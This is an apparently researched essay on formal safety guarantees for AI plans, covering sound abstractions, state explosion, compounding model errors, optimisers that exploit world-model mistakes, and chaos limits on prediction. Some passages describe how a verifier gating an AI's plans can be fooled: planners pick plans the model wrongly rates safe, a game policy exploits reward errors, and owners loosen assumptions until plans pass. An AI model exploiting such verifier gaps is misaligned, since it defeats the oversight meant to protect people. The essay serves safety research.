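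However, data alone can never show that something is impossible. Nazeri and colleagues note that every upper probability in their abstraction is above zero, because a transition absent from the data might still be possible. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that the boxes may be large enough to touch regions no observation reached.

Suppose engineers watch a Cool reactor for 1,000 steps and never see it jump straight to Hot. With 95% confidence, they can conclude only that the probability of a jump is below about 0.003. If this number replaces the zero in the reactor example, the bound for two steps more than doubles, from 0.005 to about 0.011. To justify the zero, the engineers need a reason from outside the data, such as a physical limit on how fast the reactor can heat up. Connecting a model to the scale below can therefore make its bounds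 much tighter.

### State explosion

The simplest way to tighten a bound is to use smaller regions. In another of Gracia and Lahijanian's tests, on a vehicle with two variables, increasing the number of regions from 901 to 5,626 raised the interval method's guarantee from 0.65 to 0.96. It also increased the computing time from under a minute to 19 minutes.

Adding variables takes far more computation. With ten intervals per variable, a model with d variables has 10ᵈ regions. Researchers call this exponential growth state explosion. Memory runs out even sooner, because an interval Markov decision process may need two numbers for every pair of regions. The table applies Nazeri and colleagues' formulas to a system with one action.

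| Variables | Regions | Numbers to store for every pair of regions | Numbers to store in factored form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 200 million | 800,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 2 trillion | 120 million |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2 trillion |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10²² |

The factored form saves memory by treating one variable at a time. For each region, it stores the probability that the next position falls in each interval, then the same for the next speed, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any combination. This works only if the random disturbances to the different variables are independent. The number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the factored form only delays state explosion.

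With a similar method, Mathiesen and colleagues guaranteed a success probability above 0.95 for systems with six and seven variables, on which existing tools gave only trivial results. The table below shows some of the best results from the two more recent papers.

| System | Variables | Regions | Guaranteed success | Computing time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum that must swing upright | 2 | 40,000 | 90.8% | 1.6 minutes | Nazeri and colleagues |
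| Vehicle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 125,000 | 92.2% | 17 minutes | Nazeri and colleagues |
| Robot moving on a plane | 4 | 810,000 | 86.8% | 2.3 hours | Nazeri and colleagues |
| Vehicle with friction and noisy steering | 3 | 27,001 | 70.7% | 28 minutes | Gracia and Lahijanian |
| Temperatures of four rooms | 4 | 20,737 | 97.5% | 7 minutes | Gracia and Lahijanian |

Nazeri and colleagues' times cover only building the abstraction. They used a laptop with 18 gigabytes of memory. The older, unfactored method could not handle the robot on that laptop because it would have needed about 80 gigabytes. Larger computers would help, but with ten intervals per variable, each extra variable multiplies the number of regions by ten.

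These guarantees are also far from the one-in-ten-thousand risk that Dalrymple gives as an example for ARIA's programme. For the robot on a plane, the guarantee allows a failure probability of up to 13%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because failure includes never reaching the goal, which may be harmless. Still, a bound that is good enough for a benchmark may be hundreds of times too loose for a safety case.

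The amount of data is another obstacle. Nazeri and colleagues drew 25,000 observations for each combination of region and action to get these results. For the robot, which has nine actions, the total is about 180 billion observations. A simulator can supply them within hours, but a real robot taking one step per second would need more than 5,000 years. In practice, the observations would have to come from a simulator, so the guarantee would depend on how accurately the simulator models the real robot and its surroundings.

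Some large systems are easier to analyze than their number of variables suggests. *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the calculation for many agents that share a goal but whose movements don't affect one another. This might suit a fleet of well-separated drones, but not people in an epidemic, who infect one another, or power stations, which share a grid.

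A good choice of coarse variables can help even more. A hospital ward with 100 beds, each free or occupied, has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. If only the number of occupied beds matters, 101 states are enough. A multi-scale model will have to rely on simplifications like this, because no computer could handle a grid over all the variables.

### Sound bounds in finite time

One commenter on the Open Agency Architecture doubted that verification was feasible even in principle. They argued that the verifier must either run out of computing budget before checking every state and action, or group them and depend on the quality of the grouping.

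davidad, in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, agreed that the verifier has to group an uncountable set of states into finitely many, and he expected machines to learn most of the groupings. But he maintained that it can still calculate a sound bound in finite time. A poor grouping makes the bound looser, not false. If the bound is too loose to justify confidence in the AI's plan, the plan never leaves its box, and the project is a flop instead of a catastrophe.

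He is right about the mathematics. The reactor can have uncountably many temperatures, but dividing them into three ranges is enough for a valid bound. Even a single region, with every probability allowed to be anywhere between 0 and 1, gives a sound abstraction. That abstraction takes no time to compute, but it can't rule anything out. The computing time goes into making the bound tight.

But if the inputs to the calculation are wrong, looseness is not the only problem. The bound holds for the detailed model, which may itself be wrong. The method of Nazeri and colleagues also relies on a known limit on how sharply the system responds to small changes. If someone sets that limit too low, the boxes are too small and the verifier may approve something dangerous.

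People could be tempted to make this mistake because sound bounds are loose. If the verifier rejects every plan, its owners can spend a year refining the abstraction, or they can get the next plan approved by assuming that people move a little more slowly. A failure to verify a plan is harmless only if the owners accept the rejection.

Davidad does not expect existing verification methods to scale well, so he wants powerful AI to search for the proofs. He favours algorithms whose speed depends on clever guesses but whose correctness does not. One example is branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and discards those that a bound can settle. In the reactor example, an AI might guess that it should split the OK state, which would lower the bound from 0.0975 to 0.005. If it split a different state, it would waste time, but the bound would still be valid. The search would still need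 a good framework for composing models, which davidad considers "the hard part".

### The case of unknown software flaws

The hardest test in these discussions is the zero-day, an unknown software flaw that could defeat even a guarantee that users can always see which programs are running. A model that doesn't include the locations of the flaws can't distinguish flawed programs from flawless ones, just as the merged reactor model can't distinguish Cool from Warm. A sound abstraction therefore has to allow for a flaw in every program.

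The commenter who raised the case assumed the guarantee would rate states, so any computer with an exploitable flaw would count as unsafe. Another commenter proposed rating actions instead. The verifier might approve adding up a column of numbers but reject sending a strangely formed file to the program that controls the screen. Training would penalize the AI whenever the model could not rule out an exploit, so the AI should learn to prefer simple actions that are easy to verify.

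The first commenter agreed that rating actions would be easier, but guessed in 2023 that no competitive method was coming soon. A model that rates actions would still need enough detail to approve some of them, and a third commenter argued that being cautious therefore gains little. If the model can't distinguish an exploit from safe code, it has to reject both, and the AI could never run any code. The commenter thought that telling them apart would probably take nearly as much intelligence as the AI has.

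That conclusion is too pessimistic for code the AI writes. The verifier can require a proof along with the code, as Tegmark and Omohundro's chips would, and checking a proof is easier than finding one. The objection is stronger for the operating system and other existing programs underneath, which may have no proof and may contain actual flaws. The developer would then have to verify those programs, replace them, or limit the AI to a few operations that cannot reach the unverified parts.

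Rejecting every action that cannot be proved safe in the model also doesn't protect against effects the model omits. In some memory chips, a program can repeatedly read one row of memory and so change data in a neighbouring row that it has no permission to access. This action would be provably safe in a model that covers only software, where reading never changes anything. To catch it, the detailed model would have to include the physics of the chip.

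A defender of the approach replied that many useful guarantees need only a small model. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. In the same way, they might prove that an AI never copies itself to an outside computer. The third commenter answered that the relevant cases are those that ordinary verification cannot handle. The defender then suggested a detailed model of the human body, which could show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. Such a model would go beyond checking software, but it would have to be precise enough to show that most harmless chemicals are safe, and nobody has built one.

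Davidad thinks his plan is most likely to fail through paralysis, in which the AI system does nothing, and he gave the plan about a 30% chance of working in time. He thinks some valuable tasks could avoid it. His example is building robots that install solar panels without injuring animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talk to people only through a highly structured script. The script removes much of the need to model persuasion, and the verifier could treat animals as the robot arm's shield treats people, by assuming a limit on how fast they move.

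Such a task is useful because people can say in advance what the robots should do. Joe Collman, replying to davidad, doubted that a system could be helpful in ways its designers had not considered yet be unable to cause harm, because allowing unexpected help seems to allow harm too. With a sound model, the verifier may approve an unexpected plan if the model can bound all the relevant effects. If the model's bounds are loose, unexpected plans are the ones the verifier is most likely to reject.

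## How fast do errors grow when approximate models are chained?

A sound abstraction lets a proof at one scale carry over to another, but most scientific models are approximations that nobody has shown to be sound. Running such a model for many steps, or feeding its output into another model, can make the errors add up or multiply. How fast they grow depends on the kind of error. A model of a chemical reactor might be right at almost every step but occasionally miss an event, such as a valve sticking, or it might be off by a hundredth of a degree at every step.

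### The chance that the model is wrong

When errors are occasional, a bound from Dalrymple and colleagues applies. The probability that the model is right at every one of a finite number of steps, n, is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This assumes that the chance of the model being wrong at each step is at most ε, given that it has been right so far.

A controller acting ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes. Over that time, an ε of 0.001 gives a guarantee of only 37%, and keeping it at 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001. To meet Dalrymple's example of a one-in-ten-thousand risk over the same period, ε must be about one in ten million, even if the model predicts no harm.

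The bound is cautious because it counts every error as a disaster, and most errors are harmless. But it relies on the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far, which engineers may not know. If they know only the overall chance of an error at each step, ε, then the valid lower bound on the chance of an error-free run of n steps is 1 − nε. For 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.001, that is zero, because the errors could be spread so that every run contains exactly one.

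Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, use a more detailed result called the simulation lemma, which limits the difference between a policy's value in the model and its value in the real world. The value is the sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the value is at most 1/(1 − γ). This number is also used as the effective horizon, which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

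Let ε now be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. If the model has the rewards right, the lemma is

|V − V̂| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²,

where V is the true value and V̂ the predicted one. The error can therefore grow with the square of the horizon. A longer horizon gives the model more chances to go wrong, and each mistake affects more of the rewards that follow.

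Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this formula overestimates the error over long horizons. It adds a further ε at every step, even after the misplaced share has passed 100%. They instead tracked how much the true and predicted distributions overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, the same expression as in the framework paper, and the bound becomes

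|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

The table compares the two for a γ of 0.99, where no value can exceed 100.

| Probability misplaced at each step | Original bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 10% | 990 | 90.8 |

No proof can tighten the bound in the last column. Lobel and Parr describe a system that stays in a rewarding state forever, and a model of it that moves to an unrewarding state with probability ε per step. The error in that case equals their bound exactly. A tighter guarantee therefore requires a better model or more knowledge of where its errors lie.

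By the same reasoning, if we treat harm as a state the system can never leave, the true probability of harm within n steps can exceed the predicted probability by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

### The size of a numerical error

A model that is slightly wrong at every step has a 100% chance of being wrong, so we need to calculate how far its prediction ends up from the truth instead.

Let f be the true rule that turns one state into the next, and let f̂ be the model's version, which is off by at most δ from any starting state. Let L be the largest factor by which one step of f can stretch the gap between two states. After n steps, the true state is x and the predicted one is x̂, with a gap of e(n) between them. The next gap has two sources. The model adds a new error of at most δ, and the true dynamics stretch the old gap to at most L·e(n). Therefore

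e(n+1) ≤ L·e(n) + δ.

If the first state is exactly right, repeating this n times gives

e(n) ≤ δ(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = δ(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply nδ when L is 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a formula of this kind as the standard account of compounding error. The table shows the bound for a δ of 0.001.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
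| 50 | 0.0099 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.1 | 138 |

With an L of 0.9, the error never exceeds δ/(1 − L), or 0.01, however long the model runs. With an L of 1.1, making δ a thousand times smaller would allow only about 72 more steps before the bound reached the same size.

When L is below 1, nearby trajectories draw together, which is called contraction. A warm room loses heat faster than a cool one, so two predictions of a room's temperature that start a degree apart get closer over time. But when a pole is balanced on its end, a small difference in angle grows until the pole falls, and in chaotic systems such as the weather, small differences grow exponentially on average. Engineers can sometimes create contraction with a feedback controller, such as one that pushes the pole back towards upright so that different starting angles converge.

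Measurements of learned models show that contraction can be hard to achieve by training alone. In *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, Bhand and Joshi (2026) started small neural networks from pairs of different states and measured how much the gap between them changed over 20 steps. On videos of moving handwritten digits, the gap grew by a factor of about 5 at the 95th percentile of pairs. Training the networks to keep their long predictions consistent with later observations reduced this factor to 1.01 and halved the prediction error.

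The same training did not produce contraction in two standard control problems, where actions also affect the outcome. The factor by which errors grew over 20 steps fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 for a swinging pendulum, and stayed near 3 for a pole balanced on a cart. A factor of 3 over 20 steps is only about 1.06 per step, but at that rate errors would grow by a factor of 243 over 100 steps.

Even a contracting model makes errors if the real system expands. Two real states that start close together move apart while the model's predictions for them converge, so at least one prediction must be wrong. A safety proof also needs contraction to hold everywhere the system might go, and testing a sample of state pairs cannot show that. *ECG-WM* (2026), which models how treatments change the heart's electrical signals, acknowledges that its error analysis assumes contraction and that training does not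 establish it.

### Errors passed between scales

The calculation is similar when different models form a chain, because the output error of one is the input error of the next. Suppose model i turns an input error e into an output error of at most Lᵢe + δᵢ. After three models, the error is at most

L₃L₂δ₁ + L₃δ₂ + δ₃.

The sensitivities multiply, so errors at the start of the chain can matter most. If an AI manages an epidemic with models of vaccine molecules, patients, infections and the power grid, and each model has a sensitivity of 3, the bound multiplies an error in the molecular model by 27, because the error passes through the three later models.

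A sensitivity below 1 shrinks errors instead. For example, a hospital's electricity use may barely depend on how well one drug works. But sensitivities can be very large near a threshold. Suppose the vaccine model is uncertain by about 10%, so each infected person might infect 0.95 or 1.05 others. Starting from 1,000 new cases, 20 rounds of infection would lead to about 360 new cases per round at the lower rate and 2,650 at the higher one. The right response might be to do nothing in the first case and to impose a lockdown in the second.

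Feedback between scales carries errors back to the model they came from, where they add up. For example, more infections lead to a lockdown, which changes how people meet, which changes the number of infections. If each trip round the loop multiplies an error by at most g, a new error δ grows to at most δ + gδ + g²δ + …, which equals δ/(1 − g) when g is below 1. This bound is twice the original error when g is 0.5 and ten times the original when g is 0.9. When g is 1 or more, the sum has no finite limit, so this method cannot bound the error, even if the coupled system is stable.

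Modellers therefore need to know how sensitive each model is as well as how accurate it is. *Learning Stable Controlled Dynamical Systems via Input-Contraction Neural Differential Models* (2026) derives a limit on sensitivity for a type of neural network, so that a bounded difference in the inputs gives a bounded difference in the outputs, provided the network satisfies a contraction condition. It is unclear how anyone would establish a similar limit for a model of a government's decisions, since a minister may reverse a policy in response to a tiny change in a forecast.

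A model made of linked parts can also be wrong about which parts are linked. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) analyses these errors together with errors about the parts themselves, because the two interact over time. If an epidemic model omits a commuter route, for example, better data on each town won't correct the omission.

### Why sets of possible states swell

A verifier can carry forward a set that contains every state the system might be in, rather than a single prediction. This is sound, but the set usually grows faster than the real uncertainty. The true set soon has a complicated shape, so the verifier encloses it in a simpler one, such as a box. The corners of the box contain states that cannot occur, and the next step carries those forward too. Researchers call this excess growth the wrapping effect.

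Suppose the possible states form a square and each step of the system turns it by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the turned square has sides 1.41 times as long. If the verifier replaces the square with this box at every step, the sides are 16 times their original length after eight steps, although the real square has only turned back to where it started. L is exactly 1 here, so all of the growth comes from the method of proof.

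A verifier can avoid much of this by treating several steps as one calculation and drawing the box only at the end. In the example, eight turns make a full circle, so a single calculation would return the original square. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) describes both approaches for systems controlled by neural networks and identifies scalability as the main difficulty with the tighter one. A verifier can also use more flexible shapes than boxes and simplify them occasionally. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) reports that a standard simplification method adds significant error when there are many variables, and reduces this error by treating the physical variables and the controller's internal variables separately.

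The same problem can arise when models at different scales are linked. A hospital model might pass on two ranges, 100 to 200 patients who need intensive care and 20 to 40 nurses who are off sick. If both numbers rise and fall with the same outbreak, 200 patients with only 20 absent nurses may be impossible. But the two ranges form a box, and the next model has to allow for every combination in it. Passing on the relationship between the numbers as well would keep the set of combinations smaller, but it would make the interface between the models more complicated.

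### Optimisation finds the model's mistakes

Engineers usually estimate ε or δ by averaging a model's error over recorded situations. An AI that plans with the model searches for plans that score well in it, so it does not encounter those situations at random. A plan can score well because it is good or because the model is wrong about it.

Suppose an AI compares a million plans, and the model wrongly rates 100 of them as safe. Choosing at random would give a one in ten thousand chance of picking one of those 100. But if they also look more profitable than all the others, the AI will always pick one of them.

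*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot trained mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse. The robot may discover a shortcut it has rarely visited that seems to offer a high reward. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the data include none of the forklifts that use it. Once the robot's policy changes to take the shortcut, an error estimate from the main corridor no longer applies.

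*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that such mistakes are very hard to rule out. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another when the real ranking is the reverse. If an AI can adjust its policy continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or every policy scores the same. This is true even among nearly optimal policies. The idea behind the proof is that, unless the same small changes are always improvements in both the model and the real world, some small change raises the score in the model and lowers it in reality.

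The reversal may be too small to matter, however. The paper also shows that its size is at most about ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is again the share of probability that the model misplaces. This limit is 100ε for an effective horizon of 10 steps and 10,000ε for 100 steps. Over 100 steps, a model that misplaced one ten-thousandth of the probability could therefore reverse a ranking by up to about 1 point on a scale of 100. But ε has to be the worst error over all states and actions, not the average error in a test.

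Checking plans against a worst-case bound from a sound abstraction is safer than relying on a single prediction. If the abstraction is sound, no dangerous plan passes the check, so a search cannot find one that does. This protection fails when the model omits something, and a powerful search makes the omission more dangerous.

### Errors measured in learned models

Recent experiments show both compounding and exploitation of model errors. *SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict the flight of a small drone. After 60 steps, or three seconds, a standard model's error was about 2.4 times as large when it used its own earlier predictions as when it received the true recent states. The ratio was about 1.4 for the paper's own model, which predicts a compact internal description of the flight.

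Other methods also slow error growth. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained with one-step models got clearly worse as the simulated horizon grew from one step to five, while policies trained with a model that generates a whole sequence at once still performed well at 31 steps. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested models that describe situations in words, planting a false fact in the description. The false fact persisted in step-by-step prediction, but its effect faded in a method that did not reuse its own predicted states. These methods reduce errors but do not bound them, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that no known remedy eliminates the problem.

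Learned models also tend to err in the dangerous direction, predicting success for actions that fail, because their training data contain mostly successes. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a world model to evaluate 484 sequences of robot actions that had failed in a simulator. It scored about 80% of them on the successful side of the scale. The researchers then altered successful actions, ran each altered version to see whether it worked, and trained the model on these versions. Across four training runs, the share of failed sequences scored as successful fell to between 30% and 43%.

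In the run with the lowest share, however, false alarms about actions that worked rose from 31% to 38%. On a set of longer tasks, the model rated nearly everything as a failure both before and after the extra training, so it looked cautious but could not tell success from failure. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared robot policies in learned models and in a simulator, and found a related bias. Two of the models consistently overestimated how often the policies would succeed, especially for the weaker policies, so bad policies looked closer to good ones than they were.

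The clearest case of exploitation is from a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's towers and base. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy entirely inside a learned model of the game, in simulated episodes of 1,400 steps, and tested it in the real game. The policy won about 30 of 60 games. Further training cut this to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates, and this collapse happened repeatedly.

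None of Kieto's measurements inside the model showed the collapse. In the real games, the heroes fought less and less. The model gave too much reward for gaining experience safely and penalised deaths, so avoiding fights looked better in simulation than it was.

The model predicted the right number of destroyed towers on the kind of games it was trained on, but 1.79 times the real number on games that the final policy played. After 200 steps of those games, its predictions of the heroes' and towers' health were worse than assuming that nothing would change. A developer who had checked only the kind of games used in training would have underestimated the model's error on the final policy's games.

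### Keeping errors small

One response is to prove an error bound for each link instead of estimating it. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) replaces a complicated system of equations with a neural network and proves that the two differ by at most a set amount throughout a given region. That amount is a δ that holds for every state in that region, including any that an optimiser might seek out. But the bound only limits the difference between the network and the equations, so somebody still has to show that the equations describe the real system.

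When no equations are available, statistics can provide a weaker bound. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) controlled robots from camera images with a learned model. They measured the model's one-step errors on data it had not been trained on and set a limit that the next error would exceed with only a small probability. To keep the total chance of failure over T steps below a target, they allowed each step 1/T of that target. Their planner then calculated how these errors could spread, given the controller's corrections, and accepted only plans whose whole range of outcomes was safe.

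In simulation, the method kept the robots safe in 94% to 100% of runs on three tasks. A planner with the same safety rules but no allowance for spreading errors kept them safe in only 31% of runs when moving a cube below a height limit, and in 69% when moving a rope around an obstacle.

The guarantee assumes that errors during operation resemble those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues support this assumption by keeping the robot in situations like the ones they had sampled. With a stronger optimiser, the assumption would be less likely to hold, because good new plans often lead to situations unlike those in the calibration data. The guarantee can also require a lot of data. For a total risk of one in ten thousand over 1,000 steps, each step may fail with a probability of one in ten million, and by their formula the calibration would need about ten million observations to give any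 finite limit.

Monitoring helps protect a system when an assumption fails during operation. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends checking whether observations are recent, whether the model still applies and whether a backup action remains possible, with a separate safety filter deciding what the robot may do. *CoCoNav* (2026), a similar approach for robots that move through crowds, updates its error bounds from recent observations and checks both a main plan and a contingency plan. If neither is safe within those bounds, the robot brakes. The paper also notes that large error bounds can leave a planner with no acceptable plan, which is again the problem of vacuous bounds.

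Frequent correction from observation is the most powerful remedy, because each measurement resets the numerical error. If L is 1.1, δ is 0.001, and a sensor accurate to 0.001 measures the state every five steps, the error stays below 0.008 indefinitely. Without those measurements, it could reach 138 after 100 steps. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step, found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. The paper attributes this to the short horizon and suggests that replanning also helped.

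Kieto corrected the model itself by continually retraining it on the policy's newest real games, and penalised the policy for straying from the best version tested so far. The win rate rose from 34% to 70% on one side of the game. Neither this policy nor the opponent's ever won when playing the other side. The process used about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions of the policy. Nobody could correct a model of pandemics or power grids this way, because an AI would have to fail too many times in the real world.

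Correction also shortens the period over which the proof needs accurate predictions. SARA shield, the safety layer for a robot arm, always has a verified way to stop, so its predictions need to be accurate only until the arm is at rest, rather than for a whole working day. Numerical error therefore has very little time to grow, although the chance that some assumption is wrong still accumulates over the day.

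The same approach is harder to apply to slower systems, such as epidemics. Grid operators measure their network many times a second, but an infection may not appear in case counts for days, and no action stops an epidemic as quickly as braking stops a car. An AI managing an epidemic would need a proof covering at least the weeks between a decision and the first reliable sign that the decision had gone wrong, plus the time needed to correct the problem.

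## Does chaos rule out long-range guarantees?

Some model errors grow because the real system is chaotic, meaning that two nearly identical starting states lead to very different outcomes, even when the rules contain no randomness. A better model can't remove this sensitivity. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore consider the objection that chaos might make a sufficiently accurate world model impossible even in principle. This is a strong objection only to some guarantees, because many safety properties don't depend on exactly what will happen.

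### The prediction horizon

A simple rule can produce chaos. One example is to repeatedly replace a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). If one sequence starts from 0.3 and another from 0.300001, the gap between them doubles at each step on average, so their values are effectively unrelated after about 20 steps.

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast such gaps grow. If δ₀ is a tiny initial error, the error after a time t is about

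δ(t) ≈ δ₀ exp(λt).

Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give the formal definition, which takes the average growth rate over an unlimited time for an error that starts out vanishingly small:

λ = lim(t→∞) lim(δ₀→0) (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀).

When λ is positive, errors double every 0.69/λ units of time, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

Now let Δ be the largest error a user can tolerate. The prediction stops being useful at the time T when δ₀ exp(λT) = Δ. Taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

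T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Suppose errors in a forecast double every two days and can grow a hundredfold before the forecast becomes useless. Then the growth rate λ is about 0.35 per day and the horizon is about 13 days. Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error, measuring the starting state ten times more accurately adds only about 7 days.

| Initial error | Horizon |
|---|---|
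| Today's | 13 days |
| 10 times smaller | 20 days |
| 100 times smaller | 27 days |
| 1 million times smaller | 53 days |

A forecast for a full year would need an initial error about 10⁵³ times smaller than today's. Still, the formula sets no absolute limit on prediction, since a small enough initial error would allow a forecast of any length.

### Why small scales can impose an absolute limit

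There may be an absolute limit on how far ahead the atmosphere can be forecast. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that people usually trace the butterfly effect to a model of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. Forecasts in that model can reach arbitrarily far ahead if the initial error is small enough. But in 1969 Lorenz proposed that, in flows with many scales of motion, two almost identical states would become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time, and that reducing the initial difference could not extend this time.

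Errors grow faster at smaller scales. Errors in the position and strength of a large storm system double about every three days. Errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies within and below the clouds double faster still. These scales affect one another, so an error in an eddy soon changes the cloud and eventually the storm.

Palmer illustrates the limit with an imaginary weather model that receives perfect observations. The model divides the atmosphere into boxes, treats the air in each box as uniform, and forecasts storms well for 7 days. Halving the size of the boxes lets the model include smaller motions. But if errors in those motions double in half the time, the improvement adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on:

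7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

Even with infinitely many halvings, the forecast would never reach beyond 14 days.

The theory of turbulence gives a similar series. The time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to its size raised to the power ⅔, so an eddy half as large turns over in about 0.63 of the time. In an argument that Valadão and colleagues review, an error takes about one turnover time to spread from one scale to the next larger one. If the largest eddies turn over in a time T₀, an error that starts in the smallest eddies reaches the largest after about

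T₀ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) ≈ 2.7 T₀,

however small the smallest eddies are.

Whether the series has a finite sum depends on how the flow's energy is distributed across scales. Let k be the wavenumber, which is larger for smaller motions, and let the energy fall off as k⁻ᵖ. *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), from the European weather forecasting centre ECMWF, gives a scaling argument that the time an error spends at each scale is proportional to k raised to the power (p − 3)/2. The sum is therefore finite only if p is below 3, and p is 5/3 for the turbulence in the last example. If p were 3, the error would spend the same time at every scale, and each halving would extend the forecast by the same amount.

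According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that he combined equations for two-dimensional flow with a 5/3 energy distribution. There is also no rigorous proof that the full equations of fluid motion have this absolute limit on predictability, and Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether they do.

The limit may hold in practice even if the mathematics allows an exception. Valadão and colleagues point out that the exponential formula applies to turbulence only while errors are smaller than the motions of the smallest eddies. For a wind of 10 metres per second over one kilometre, the largest eddies turn over in about 100 seconds. By their formula, predicting another 100 seconds ahead while errors are that small would require an initial error about 10¹³⁷⁰⁰ times smaller. The random thermal motion of molecules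 would matter long before the error could be reduced that far. In their simulations of a simplified turbulent flow, two copies that started identically still diverged when their thermal noise differed. A world model derived perfectly from the laws of molecules would therefore not escape the limit, because nobody could measure every molecule.

A wind-tunnel experiment supports Lorenz's idea. In *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence*, Granero Belinchon, Bourgoin and Dubrulle (2026) searched a 1,000-second recording for moments when the wind speed at one point had followed almost the same course, and compared what happened next. They used this method because they could not restart a turbulent flow with one tiny change. At first the differences grew exponentially, and closer matches stayed closer. Later, the size of the difference no longer depended on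 how close the match had been. Finally, the wind speeds differed as much as those at two random times.

### What weather models show about the limit

Lorenz (1975) noted that theory shows predictability must eventually decay, but not how quickly. Estimates of the time limit therefore come from models. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual figure of two weeks to a 1966 study of an early global model, in which errors doubled every five days. In the more recent studies they review, the limit is about 15 to 17 days at middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

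Machine-learned models now match or beat physics-based ones on many measures of forecast accuracy. Their ordinary errors also grow at a familiar rate, doubling every 33 to 37 hours in the models that *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) examined. But they behave differently when the initial error is tiny. Palmer describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the initial error a thousand times smaller than usual. The small-scale errors grew very quickly in a physics-based model, as Lorenz's theory predicts, but not in Pangu-Weather, a machine-learned model.

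Newer models have the same problem. In *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect*, Selz and Craig (2026) found that none of the AI models they tested reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no sign of a fundamental limit on prediction, while others had one only because of numerical noise. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four models that each produce many possible forecasts. Errors moved from small scales to large ones in all four, but none reproduced the rapid early growth of errors at small scales.

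The training data are a likely cause. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that these data leave out small, fast motions, so the models learn the average effect of those motions but not the rapid error growth they cause. They tested this with Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With the 1-hour network, the growth of tiny errors was much closer to that in physics-based models, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour network.

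They also trained networks on a simple chaotic system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network given only the slow variables had a Lyapunov exponent about one-eighth of the true value, and it forecast those variables better than a network given all of them.

This is an advantage in forecasting but could be dangerous in a safety proof. If a verifier started such a model from a very precise measurement, the range of predicted outcomes weeks later might be far too narrow. The verifier could then approve a plan that would fail in the real atmosphere. Accurate forecasts are therefore not enough to show that a model represents uncertainty correctly.

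Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. They took GraphCast, another machine-learned model, and adjusted its starting conditions so that its forecasts matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. For 732 start times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of longer experiments, forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and had detectable skill for 33. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly. Durran and Gingrich (2014) had proposed that errors at large scales may often limit forecasts of regional weather.

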